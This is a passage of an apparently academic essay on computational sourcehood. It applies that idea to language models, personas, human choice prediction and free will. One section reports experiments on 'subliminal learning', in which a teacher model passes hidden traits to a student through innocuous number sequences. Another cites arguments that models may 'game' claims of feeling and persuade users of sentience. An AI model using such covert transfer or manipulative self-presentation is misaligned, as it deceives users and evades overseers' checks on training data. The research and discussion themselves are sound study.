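Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used probes and interventions to find out which method language models learn. Their models had to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. For example, if the objects start as ABCDE, swapping the first and fourth gives DBCAE, and then moving C to the end gives DBAEC. Many other state-tracking problems can be translated into the five-object version.

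The main experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. Li and colleagues generated a million series of 100 rearrangements, kept a tenth of them for analysis, and trained the model to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. They then compared its activations with what several possible methods would produce. In the ideal case, a probe should be able to read the following shares of the 100 orders:

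| Method | After layer 3 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One rearrangement at a time | 3% | 6% |
| Pairwise combination | 8% | 64% |

A third possible method would find all the orders within a fixed number of layers, however long the series. A probe's accuracy would then jump to 100% at that point.

Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a series, which changed the model's final answer. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the series up to a certain position, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model uses the pairwise method, the length they have to restore grows exponentially from layer to layer, because each layer combines longer blocks.

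Some models matched the pairwise method on both tests. Others first computed whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce the final order, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used pairwise combination to find the right one. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model processed the rearrangements one at a time. They stress that a model using a given method must show that method's patterns, but that showing the patterns does not prove the model uses the method.

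The design partly explains why the models did not copy the process. The step-by-step method in the study needs one layer for each rearrangement, so a model with a few dozen layers could use it only near the beginning of a series of 100. With enough layers, the models might have copied more.

Which of the two methods that appeared a model learned was partly accidental, since some models that differed only in the order of their training examples learned different methods. Li and colleagues could also influence the choice through earlier training. Models first trained to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even later used that information, while models that started untrained and first learned to continue artificial "documents" with recurring topics always learned the plain pairwise method. Both kinds of model worked well up to about the length of series used in training and then failed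 abruptly, although those with the plain pairwise method generally did better on longer series.

So finding a structure in one successful network does not show that every successful network must contain it. A researcher who had examined only one model might have concluded that tracking the objects requires counting swaps.

### What counts as a step in a network

It is also unclear how to apply Krumm and Müller's definition to the transformers in the two studies. If each layer counts as one step, a transformer with 16 layers has at most 17 configurations, including its input, which is too few to copy a sequence of 100 states.

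But one can also run these transformers from left to right, since each position uses only the symbols up to that point. The researchers trained them to output the state at every position, so an observer can read every state in order from the last layer. By this standard, a network that uses the pairwise method would simulate the process, at least as far as its answers are right.

This seems too generous. Suppose a pairwise network has to output all eight states for 10110100. It outputs "even" as the seventh state, but it finds the eighth by combining the parities of 1011 and 0100, without using the seventh. Changing the seventh state to "odd" would therefore leave the eighth the same, whereas in the odd-even machine it would change the eighth too.

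The definition of ⪯ requires the images to appear in order, but it doesn't require each one to lead to the next. The equation for causal abstraction does require this, if the permitted interventions include changes to individual states. Adding this requirement to ⪯ would exclude the pairwise network. It would also fit John's concern better, because he wants his memory to lead to the omelette, not just appear before it.

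### Where copying is more likely

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry forward a single set of activations. If such a network cannot reread earlier symbols and the input could end after any symbol, its activations have to distinguish odd from even at every step, for the reason given in the discussion of causal states. In Liu and colleagues' tests, recurrent networks gave perfect answers on unusual and longer strings, where the transformers failed.

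Transformers can learn to work this way too. Liu and colleagues had some of them write down each intermediate state and read it back as input, and encouraged them to attend mainly to recent symbols. These networks also gave perfect answers on the unfamiliar strings. This is evidence of copying, but having to write down and reread each state strongly encourages a network to copy the process.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a different kind of copy. The researchers trained transformers to predict the output of random processes with hidden internal states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, as in the earlier example with modes A and B. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

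The Mess3 process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal in a triangle. A linear projection of the trained network's activations closely matched this fractal. A linear map can create little of this detail itself, so the match is good evidence that the network distinguishes the belief states.

However, it is evidence for a copy of the ideal observer, not of the process. Mess3 is always in one of three hidden states, while the observer's probabilities can take infinitely many values. Matching activations to belief states also does not show how the network gets from one belief state to the next. It might update each belief from the previous one or calculate each afresh from all the symbols so far, as the pairwise network does with its parities.

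The computer in the safe has all its data from the start, so it is more like a transformer than a recurrent network. But most of these processes are small. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so pairwise tables are easy to store. A better test would use a process with too many states for such tables and no known shortcut, such as Wolfram's Rule 30. Researchers could give a network a random starting row, train it to predict one cell 50 rows later, and look inside it for the rows in between. Training might fail, but if it succeeded, they could change a cell in one of those rows and check whether the final cell responded as Rule 30 requires.

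## Deciding what is the source of a language model's text

Researchers who train a network on parity know which process produced its examples. A language model, a network trained to continue text word by word, has a more complicated history. It is trained on the writing of millions of people, and sometimes also on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. It then usually generates text in the voice of a character, such as a helpful assistant. If it outputs "I am afraid of being switched off", there are at least four candidates for the source: the people who wrote about fear, the teacher, the network that computes each word, and the character whose fear the sentence reports.

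### Two meanings of "source"

A process meets the *present-computation criterion* if it is present in the computation that produces the text, meaning that the computation simulates the process and the read-out function does not do the computing. The criterion is weaker than computational sourcehood because it concerns one machine rather than every machine with the same outputs.

Under the *explanatory-origin criterion*, the source of a text is the process that explains why the text is as it is rather than some other way. That process may have ended long before the text appeared. To apply the criterion, one changes or removes a candidate process, keeps everything else fixed, and checks which features of the text change.

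The studies below did not use these criteria, so the verdicts on their cases are inferences from their results, not the researchers' own conclusions.

### Machines that converse from stored answers

The two criteria give different answers for a machine that the philosopher Ned Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, one system could be intelligent and another not, even if they behaved alike in every actual and possible situation.

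Block's machine can hold a conversation of limited length. Its programmers list all possible conversations and keep those in which one party's remarks sound like an ordinary person's. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next remark. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with everything exchanged so far. Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent, even if it sounds sensible.

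Such a table would be too large to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table"), calculates that a table for conversations of 20 ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. This impracticality doesn't affect the argument, just as it didn't for Krumm and Müller's slow simulators.

Under the present-computation criterion, the machine contains no speaker. A person might hesitate between two answers before giving one, but the machine only finds an entry and prints it. A read-out could produce that hesitation only by running its own model of the person, as the clock machine's read-out runs a Turing machine.

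Yudkowsky agrees that the lookup itself is not conscious, but he asks why the table holds these entries when almost every other table of that size would hold gibberish. He calls this game "Follow-The-Improbability" and plays it against successive versions of the story:

1. Someone filled the table by running a specification of a human brain on every possible input. The brain process then explains the entries. The table is like a mobile phone, which can produce talk about consciousness because there is a person at the other end.
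2. A random device produced a vast number of tables, and something picked out one that resembles a human. Whatever did the picking explains the entries.
3. The story simply stipulates that someone drew the right table by chance. The philosopher who wrote the stipulation then explains why the story contains such a table.

Yudkowsky thinks a table that really was drawn by chance would not be conscious. He is writing about consciousness, but the origin of text can be traced in the same way. Block's table can be traced to the programmers who decided which conversations were sensible, and the table in the first version to a brain, so two tables with identical entries can have different origins.

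### Objections to both criteria

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay, *Otherwise even a GLUT would be conscious, right?*, points out that a Turing machine is little more than a lookup table with fewer symbols, and asks why that difference should matter for consciousness. The present-computation criterion distinguishes the two by how they use their tables. A Turing machine applies its small table repeatedly, with each configuration leading to the next, while the giant table needs only one lookup per reply and so has no comparable sequence.

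Deciding when the computation begins is harder. The run contains a copy of the brain process for every table entry if it includes filling the table, but none if it begins when the judge starts typing. Under Krumm and Müller's definition it contains none, because the definition compares machines from their starting configurations, which already include the table. But the choice of starting point is a convention. The same difficulty arose with Hashlife, which reuses results from earlier in a run.

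Clech objects that the location of a mechanism does not determine who or what is the source. An outside manipulator could shape a person's dispositions and way of deliberating, and she might still be rational and respond to reasons. The mechanism would be entirely inside her, but many people would feel that it mattered where the mechanism came from, which the present-computation criterion does not take into account.

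The explanatory-origin criterion has the opposite problem, because explanations have no natural place to stop. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, whose father traced the motion of a wind-up toy to the boy who wound it, then to the boy's food, and finally to the sun. The criterion is useless if it makes the sun the source of everything. John's omelette can likewise be traced to his wife, his parents and the evolution of the human brain.

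Asking what explains an output can help identify its source once one specifies a contrast, such as why John made an omelette and not pho. His memory explains that difference, while the sun helps explain why he is alive to cook. Different candidates can be the source of different features of the same output, so an answer is incomplete unless it names the feature.

A second objection is that a machine's history may leave no trace in it. Suppose one table came from a brain and an identical one came from chance. No examination of the tables could reveal which came from the brain. This is acceptable if the question is about authorship, since a plagiarised poem can also match the original letter for letter. But it means the explanatory-origin criterion cannot show what is happening inside a machine now.

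### Talk of feelings that comes from people

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became famous for suggesting that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. Birch recalls in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* that he had long expected such a headline, but not so soon. He and the philosopher Kristin Andrews responded with an essay in the magazine *Aeon*.

A passage reproduced by York University's news site, YFile (2023), argues that LaMDA's training text contains a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. One should therefore expect a form of "gaming", even if the model intends no deception, because its designers built it to imitate what a human might say. An excerpt on the LSE's website (2023) adds that a system that was not sentient could further many of its objectives by persuading users that it was.

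In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch explains why animals do not raise the same problem. If a mouse behaves as though it were sentient, the best explanation is that it is, because nobody has to worry that the mouse has learned what humans find persuasive.

By the explanatory-origin criterion, the people who wrote about their feelings are the best candidate for the source of the model's *wording*. If they had described fear differently, a model trained to continue their text would almost certainly describe it differently too. Training a model on text without any talk of feelings would test this directly.

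But the origin of the wording doesn't fully explain an utterance. A child learns the words "it hurts" from other people, but she says them now because she is in pain. Andrews and Birch's argument undermines the model's statements as evidence of feelings, though it does not prove that no internal state prompts them. Andrews and Birch also consider a model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when the user wants advertising copy. Human examples would explain the words this model uses better than they would explain why it keeps returning to the subject.

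Nobody has shown that the network meets the present-computation criterion for containing a copy of any writer's thinking. A network that predicts text very well may have to distinguish a frightened writer from a calm one, for the reason behind Shalizi and Crutchfield's lemma, but that doesn't imply it goes through the steps that made the writer frightened.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A teacher model can influence another model even when its text contains nothing about the trait in question. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

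1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, which told it that it loved cats and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 examples.
4. They trained a student, which started as the same model without the instruction about cats, on those examples.
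5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and collected 100 answers to each.

Students often named the teacher's animal more frequently after training. For wolves, the share of answers rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the student had its usual system prompt in both training and testing. A student with the same training reached only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed that prompt for the test. When the prompt in both training and testing instead introduced the model as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

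Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about how this can happen. As *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates it, one sufficiently small training step on *any* output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's in expectation, provided that the two started with the same parameters. In a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a student learned to classify digits far better than chance without ever seeing a digit's label.

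A linear approximation shows why the shared start helps. Let θ be the student's parameters and θ + *d* the teacher's, so that *d* is the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix *J* describe how small changes in the parameters affect the outputs on some number prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. A small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and the inner product of this change with *d* is a positive multiple of

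*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves in a direction that agrees with *d*, or at worst is neutral, although the prompt had nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and this argument no longer works.

The theorem does not say that a shared start is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether it is, using versions of Pythia, a family of language models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and how large the gain typically was among them.

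| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between unrelated models is thus possible but usually slight. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number had occurred in first position. These sequences preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal can therefore lie in these frequencies, which don't record the order in which the teacher produced the numbers.

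Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues regard it as a fragile product of LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues still found it when they did the same with a Pythia model. Studies of a few small models can't show what happens in commercial training, but the effect clearly occurs under some conditions.

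Under the explanatory-origin criterion, the teacher's trait is the source of the student's preference for cats over other animals. This verdict is stronger than the one about feelings because the controls vary the trait and keep the rest of the procedure the same. The experimenter who wrote the instruction about cats is an earlier origin of the preference, and the student can name cats at all because both models learned what cats are from text that people wrote. The origin can be many generations back. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracks a preference for owls through a line of students, each trained on the one before. The researchers measured how a tenth-generation student's activations differed from the original model's. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made it name owls.

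The present-computation verdict depends on how much of the teacher's computation is also in the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged the change that the teacher's instruction makes to its activations to get a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Training the student produced a closely aligned vector. Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it express the trait, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

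So the student contains an approximate copy of the *state* that the instruction created in the teacher. It also contains most of the teacher's other machinery, but only because both began as the same model. Training on the numbers did not require the student to build a copy of the teacher, so subliminal learning is poor evidence for Krumm and Müller's conjecture.

### Models that predict people's choices

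The idea of computational sourcehood began with an imagined machine that predicts what a man will eat for breakfast. The closest existing counterpart to that machine is Centaur, a model built to predict human choices in psychological experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described 160 experiments in ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They used these descriptions to train parameters added to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's parameters.

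Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on data from the rest. Its score was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the choices people made. The scores are easier to compare when converted back into probabilities.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
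| Llama without the addition | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |

Centaur also outperformed competing models when Binz and colleagues changed a familiar task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave it a task with three options after training it on similar tasks with two. In one study, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. Training it only on people's choices also made its activations more useful for predicting brain activity.

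Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanisms and could in principle fit data of any kind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching behaviour implies shared cognitive mechanisms.

Liu and Ding (2025) tested this doubt experimentally in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* According to Live Science, they replaced the instructions in multiple-choice questions with "Please choose option A". A system that followed the instruction would pick A, whatever people had answered. They take Centaur's results to show a basic limitation in understanding instructions. Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the right answers. If the same tricks work on the training and test questions, good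 scores will not reveal the problem.

By the present-computation criterion, nobody has shown that Centaur contains the steps by which any participant reached a choice. Many different methods could produce its similarity to brain activity, and Liu and Ding's result suggests that at least some of Centaur's success comes from a method unlike the participants' own. Helmholtz Munich, where Centaur's developers work, says a next step is to find out which patterns inside Centaur correspond to particular decision processes.

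The explanatory-origin verdict is more definite. The participants' choices explain Centaur's improvement over Llama, because the two models differ only in that Centaur was trained on those choices. The people who wrote Llama's training text, together with its developers, explain how well Llama did without that training. Centaur's training set included no data from the person whose choice it is predicting, but Centaur sees her earlier choices in the same experiment. Her past behaviour and the habits of thousands of other participants therefore jointly explain the prediction, though neither shows whether her reasoning took place inside the model.

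### The network or the character

Philosophers disagree about what "I" refers to when a language model writes it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the particular hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that this account focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and largely avoids the question of what we are interacting with, because it leaves out experience.

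Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* describes the system as playing a distribution of characters at once rather than one fixed role. A related theory, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), treats the Assistant as one character among many. As *R²A* (2026) summarises it, training on large amounts of text enables the network to simulate diverse personas, and later training and the conversation shape which one appears.

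Experiments support parts of this picture. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, computed a vector for each role from the activations, and located the default Assistant among them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, four personas role-played in conversation kept a substantial core of features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories lacked that core. A user who talks to a role-played pirate may therefore be talking at least partly to the Assistant, but the finding doesn't support the same conclusion about a pirate in a story.

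The network meets the present-computation criterion, but only trivially, because every machine simulates itself. The stronger condition in computational sourcehood is more informative. Suppose that two networks with different designs always give the same replies as the same character. Neither needs to contain the other's activations, so neither network meets the stronger condition. If both had to pass through the character's successive beliefs, wishes and decisions, the character would meet it. The neuron model of John had the same advantage over the particle model.

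Present evidence falls well short of showing that the character is a process in its own right. The role vectors show that three different networks represent roles, but a vector that marks "pirate" throughout a reply is more like a setting than a sequence of states that lead to one another. Researchers would have to, for instance, find where a network represents a change in the pirate's beliefs, alter that representation, and see his later decisions change accordingly. They would also have to find this in more than one network.

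The case for Chalmers's proposal depends on what changes. If a company moves a conversation to another computer with the same network, the process carries on as before, which supports his view that the hardware is not what we talk to. If the company replaces the network halfway through, the thread continues but a different process produces the replies. Under the present-computation criterion, there would then be two sources, although the user sees one conversation partner.

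The explanatory-origin criterion lets researchers separate character from network more precisely, because they can remove the character. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and had language models play the characters. At each decision, they compared the character's action with what the model did without the persona. For about three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious, holding back where the persona would press on.

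Personas affect wording more clearly. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had produced a piece of text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. So when a model plays a character from a novel, the persona, and through it the novelist, explains much of how the character talks and who he is. Most of his choices aren't evidence of the persona's influence, because the model might have made acceptable ones without it. When he refrains from something the novelist's character would have done, the model's training explains why.

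## What being the source shows about free agency and moral status

If someone proved the conjecture for a class of processes that includes John's, every machine that reproduces his breakfast choices would have to contain a step-by-step copy of his thinking, at least on most mornings. Concluding that he is the source of those choices would still require further premises that no theorem about Turing machines can establish.

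### From copies to the agent

The argument has four steps:

1. Any machine that reproduces John's choices passes, as a rule, through an image of every functionally relevant state of his brain.
2. John the agent is the collection of these functionally relevant structures, not the particular matter in his apartment.
3. So John is present wherever anyone generates, reproduces or predicts his choices.
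4. An agent who has to be present wherever a choice arises is the source of that choice.

The conjecture would establish only step 1. Krumm and Müller state step 2 openly and take step 4 for granted.

With step 2, John can answer the experimenters, who tell him that this morning's thoughts had no effect because the safe held only last night's data. If John is a structure, the safe came to hold him too, and his memory led to the omelette in both places. But it matters whether the safe held a second person or the same one. If there were two Johns, like two copies of a novel, the John in the kitchen can still complain that someone else's thoughts were enough. If John is the pattern that both share, as a novel is one work in all its copies, nobody else was involved. But then the source is a pattern, and it is less clear that a pattern can make breakfast. Krumm and Müller say the safe contained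 "another representation of John", which fits either view.

The conjecture also does not determine where John ends. The calculation starts from a scan of the whole apartment, so the copy will include the contents of the refrigerator if they affect his choice. Nothing in the mathematics marks the memory as part of John and the eggs as part of his surroundings. Clech raises a similar problem for compatibilists, who need a boundary between a person's own mechanisms and outside interference. He finds that boundary useful for explanation and law, but doubts that it is a basic division in nature.

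Krumm and Müller claim only that a positive answer "opens up the possibility" of calling John the source, and they add that the process may be only part of an agent. Even a proof would only remove one obstacle to a developed philosophical account.

### Agents that someone else designed

Source incompatibilists reject step 4. They usually argue that a manipulated agent does not act freely, and that an ordinary determined agent does not differ from a manipulated one in any relevant way. Buckareff takes this general form of the argument from Michael McKenna. Derk Pereboom's version has four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In each case, Plum meets the leading compatibilist conditions, including Frankfurt's and those of Fischer and Ravizza.

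- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene afterwards.
- In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community gave him the same tendency.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world.

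Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make him responsible in the later one. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Alfred Mele's zygote argument, another well-known manipulation argument, most resembles Case 2.

Computational sourcehood cannot supply the missing difference between Cases 2 and 4, because whether a process has it does not depend on who wrote its rules. If nobody can reproduce an ordinary Plum without copying him, the same is true of a programmed Plum with the same brain. Anyone who thinks the programmed Plum is unfree must conclude that sourcehood is not enough for freedom.

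The conjecture gives compatibilists one unusual reply. To know in advance that Plum would kill Ms White, his designers would typically have to run a copy of him first. That copy reached its decision before anyone knew what it would be, so the designers learned of the murder from the copy instead of inventing it. This reply has some force against stories in which a designer foresees a whole life, but it does not help with the second Plum, whom they built knowing what he would do. The conjecture also applies only to most inputs, so the designers could put Plum in one of the rare situations where his decision is easy to foresee.

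Buckareff replies to Pereboom by distinguishing Case 1 from ordinary determinism. He compares Case 1 to Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and chooses to produce exactly the movements the person intends. The neurophysiologist decides whether those movements happen. Buckareff concludes that Plum in Case 1 does not even act intentionally, let alone freely. He leaves Case 2 aside because nobody interferes directly in it.

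Krumm and Müller's definition does not capture this distinction. In Peacocke's example, the person's intentions all occur in the right order and an observer could read every one of them, even though someone else controls the body. To exclude the example, the definition would have to require that each configuration lead to the next without passing through another agent's decision.

Compatibilists can also accept that Plum is free and responsible in all four cases, which philosophers call a hard-line reply. This reply suits a criterion that ignores an agent's origins. But it requires rejecting the judgement that Plum is not to blame when someone presses a button to make him a murderer, and many people will be more confident of that judgement than of step 4.

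### When prior causes fix the act

Clech reaches a similar conclusion without any manipulators. For each decision, he considers the set *G* of continuations that are coherent with everything so far, and the set *D* of continuations that the complete prior causes force to happen. An agent has "substantive agency", in his terms, only if *G* has at least two members and the continuation that actually follows is not in *D*. For John, *G* might contain the omelette and the pho, but in a deterministic world *D* contains the omelette, so John fails the condition. Clech also considers a decision rule that takes extremely long to evaluate, and argues that it still determines the decision. The same applies when nobody can reproduce the determination without copying the process.

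Clech also holds that openness is not enough, because the outcome of a fair coin toss is open but is not anyone's choice. He adds that the act must come from the agent, but admits that his framework does not explain what this consists of. He also accepts that no theorem rules out a compatibilist's use of "free will" for something weaker. His argument shows that computational sourcehood differs from the property he has in mind, but not that free will requires that property.

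He also disagrees with Krumm and Müller, for whom the timing of a prediction makes no difference. In his account, the act must be the first event to single out the outcome within the system of people and devices connected to the decision. An exact prediction counts against this if someone involved could read it before the act, but not if it is sealed in a safe that nobody can consult.

Clech's preprint, which has not had peer review, also makes a much more ambitious claim about P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is a famous open question. Clech argues that they differ if certain agents exist:

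1. Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm could compute all of an agent's acts in advance.
2. Someone could then run it on a passive device that does not affect the agent. The device would single out each act before the agent did, so the act would lose its special role.
3. But a device that changes nothing about the agent should not change the status of the act. So there is no such algorithm.
4. Suppose also that each completed act leaves a short record that a computer can check in polynomial time and that fits no other act. Finding the act is then hard and checking it is easy, so P ≠ NP.

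Clech does not claim that human beings or any other known agents meet these conditions. The existence of such agents would imply P ≠ NP, so proving that they exist is at least as hard as settling whether P = NP. Someone who believes that P = NP could accept the whole argument and conclude that no such agents exist. Clech's objection to computational sourcehood does not depend on any of this.

### Storms and promise-keepers

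The definition of computational sourcehood does not mention thoughts or reasons. Suppose that no machine can reproduce the rainfall in a deterministic model of a storm without copying the storm step by step. The storm is then the source of its rain in the same sense that John is the source of his omelette. Krumm and Müller expect a large variety of processes to have this property, so they cannot treat the storm as an exception. They can say that sourcehood is only one ingredient of free agency. But then the difference between John and the storm, that a copy of John's process contains a memory and a wish, comes from psychology and not from the conjecture.

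The criterion may also be too narrow. If a woman always keeps her promises, a machine can use that rule alone to predict that she will return a book she promised to return, without simulating her deliberation. She therefore lacks computational sourcehood for this choice, although keeping a promise is a standard example of a free and responsible act. Krumm and Müller could answer that her outputs include everything she says and does, which no simple rule can reproduce. That would make her the source of her conduct as a whole, but it would not show that she is the source of any particular kept promise.

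List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a criterion that handles both cases. An entity has free will if it acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its intentions make the difference to what it does. We can test whether it meets these conditions by asking whether they are part of a good explanation of its behaviour. A storm fails because air pressure and temperature explain it better than desires do. The promise-keeper passes because she would not return the book without the intention to return it, and with that intention she would also return it in other similar circumstances. List sees no conflict between free will and being predictable.

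List agrees with Krumm and Müller that the agent is not the hardware. On his account, a person has free will but her brain does not, and an AI system could have it but the computer running the system could not. He differs from them over determinism because he requires real alternatives, which he looks for in a less detailed description of the agent's state. For example, "John misses his wife and has eggs" fits many exact brain states, some of which may lead to an omelette and others to pho. Both are possible given that description, even if John's exact brain state determines which will happen.

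This is hard to combine with computational sourcehood. Krumm and Müller represent John as a deterministic machine, who has no alternatives at that level of description. The copying would have to be described in detail and the choosing more coarsely, with both descriptions applying to the same agent. Clech warns against creating openness by omitting a determining mechanism from a model, and would object that the coarse description does this. List answers that an explanation in terms of beliefs and choices can be as good as one in terms of neurons, and that the possibilities relevant to agency are those at the level of agency.

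### Owning a mechanism by learning it

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agents control their actions only if they own the mechanism behind them, and that they come to own it by learning. Neither List nor Krumm and Müller require an agent to have acquired its way of deciding in any particular manner. Räz illustrates his argument with Projective Simulation, a type of artificial agent that chooses actions by following random links through a network. Hans Briegel and Thomas Müller had already used the model to argue that agency is compatible with *indeterminism*.

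In the simplest task, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the agent has to move the same way to block the attack. The agent does not know what the arrows mean, so at first it moves left or right with equal probability. In the basic version, each link from an arrow to a move starts with a weight of 1, and every successful block adds 1 to the weight of the link that led to it. After eight successes with the right-pointing arrow, that arrow's two links have weights 9 and 1, and the agent responds to it correctly with probability 9/10.

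Räz compares this learning agent with one that always guesses and one whose designers programmed in the correct responses. The pre-programmed agent blocks every attack, but Räz denies it even rudimentary agency because its designers chose everything it does. He is willing to grant the learner a very rudimentary form of agency because its later probabilities come from its own experience. In another version of the task, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. The pre-programmed agent would fail from then on, but the learner can adapt, and it adapts faster if it gradually forgets what it learned earlier.

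If someone copied the trained learner's weights into a new machine, the new machine would run the same process and have the same status under Krumm and Müller's definition, but by Räz's criterion it would not own its mechanism. Räz therefore has a reason to distinguish the programmed Plum from an ordinary one, but not Case 3 from Case 4, because the Plum in Case 3 learned his selfishness. Räz admits that the designers still choose the learning rule and the structure of the basic network. Whoever sets the rewards also strongly influences what the agent learns, so learning alone does not answer Pereboom.

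| Criterion | Storm | Promise-keeper | Plum in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumm and Müller's sourcehood | Possibly meets it | Does not meet it for her promises alone | Meets it if an ordinary Plum does |
| List's three conditions | Fails | Meets them | Meets them if choices best explain what he does |
| Räz's ownership by learning | Fails | Meets it if she learned to keep promises | Fails for the selfishness his designers gave him |
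| Clech's substantive agency | Fails if deterministic | Fails if prior causes fix what she does | Fails |

### Azadi's proof about autonomy

Azadi narrows sourcehood by adding biological conditions, the energy cycles and organic codes described earlier. These conditions exclude the storm, but he counts an embryo's development as a clear example of sourcehood, even though an embryo decides nothing. His central claim is that some questions about the behaviour of any autonomous agent are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every starting state. These questions have the form "Will the agent and its environment ever reach a state with property *P*?"

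Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal states depend on more than its immediate input, if its internal logic contributes to its actions, and if it both senses and changes its environment. A simple robot meets all three conditions. It moves along a row of five tiles, cleans each tile it reaches, and turns round when it senses a wall. On a middle tile it senses no wall whichever way it is going, so its direction depends on its past. That direction determines its next move, and cleaning changes the environment.

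But everything about this robot's future is decidable. The robot has two directions and five positions, and each of the five tiles is either clean or dirty, so the whole system has 2 × 5 × 2⁵ = 320 possible states. Each state determines the next, so the system must return to an earlier state within 320 steps and repeat from there. Running it for 320 steps is therefore enough to find out whether it ever reaches a state with property *P*. This means Azadi's claim does not follow from his definition.

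In his proof, he tries to turn any autonomous agent into a universal machine. He assigns the universal machine's states to the agent's internal states, *defines* the agent's decision rule as the machine's rules, and uses the environment as the tape. But the three conditions don't guarantee that the agent has enough states, follows those rules or has an unlimited environment. The robot, for example, has only two internal states and five tiles. The construction shows that some autonomous agents are universal, not that all of them are. According to an earlier theorem, the agent can also achieve arbitrary goals, but if these include every goal that a universal machine could reach, the theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove.

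Azadi then argues that undecidability implies computational irreducibility. He supposes that some algorithm can quickly predict the agent's state at any time, and tries to derive a contradiction. With such an algorithm, one could check each moment in turn until property *P* appeared. But if *P* never appeared, the search would never end, just as with an ordinary simulation. The proof also needs a way to recognise that *P* will never appear, and Azadi does not provide one.

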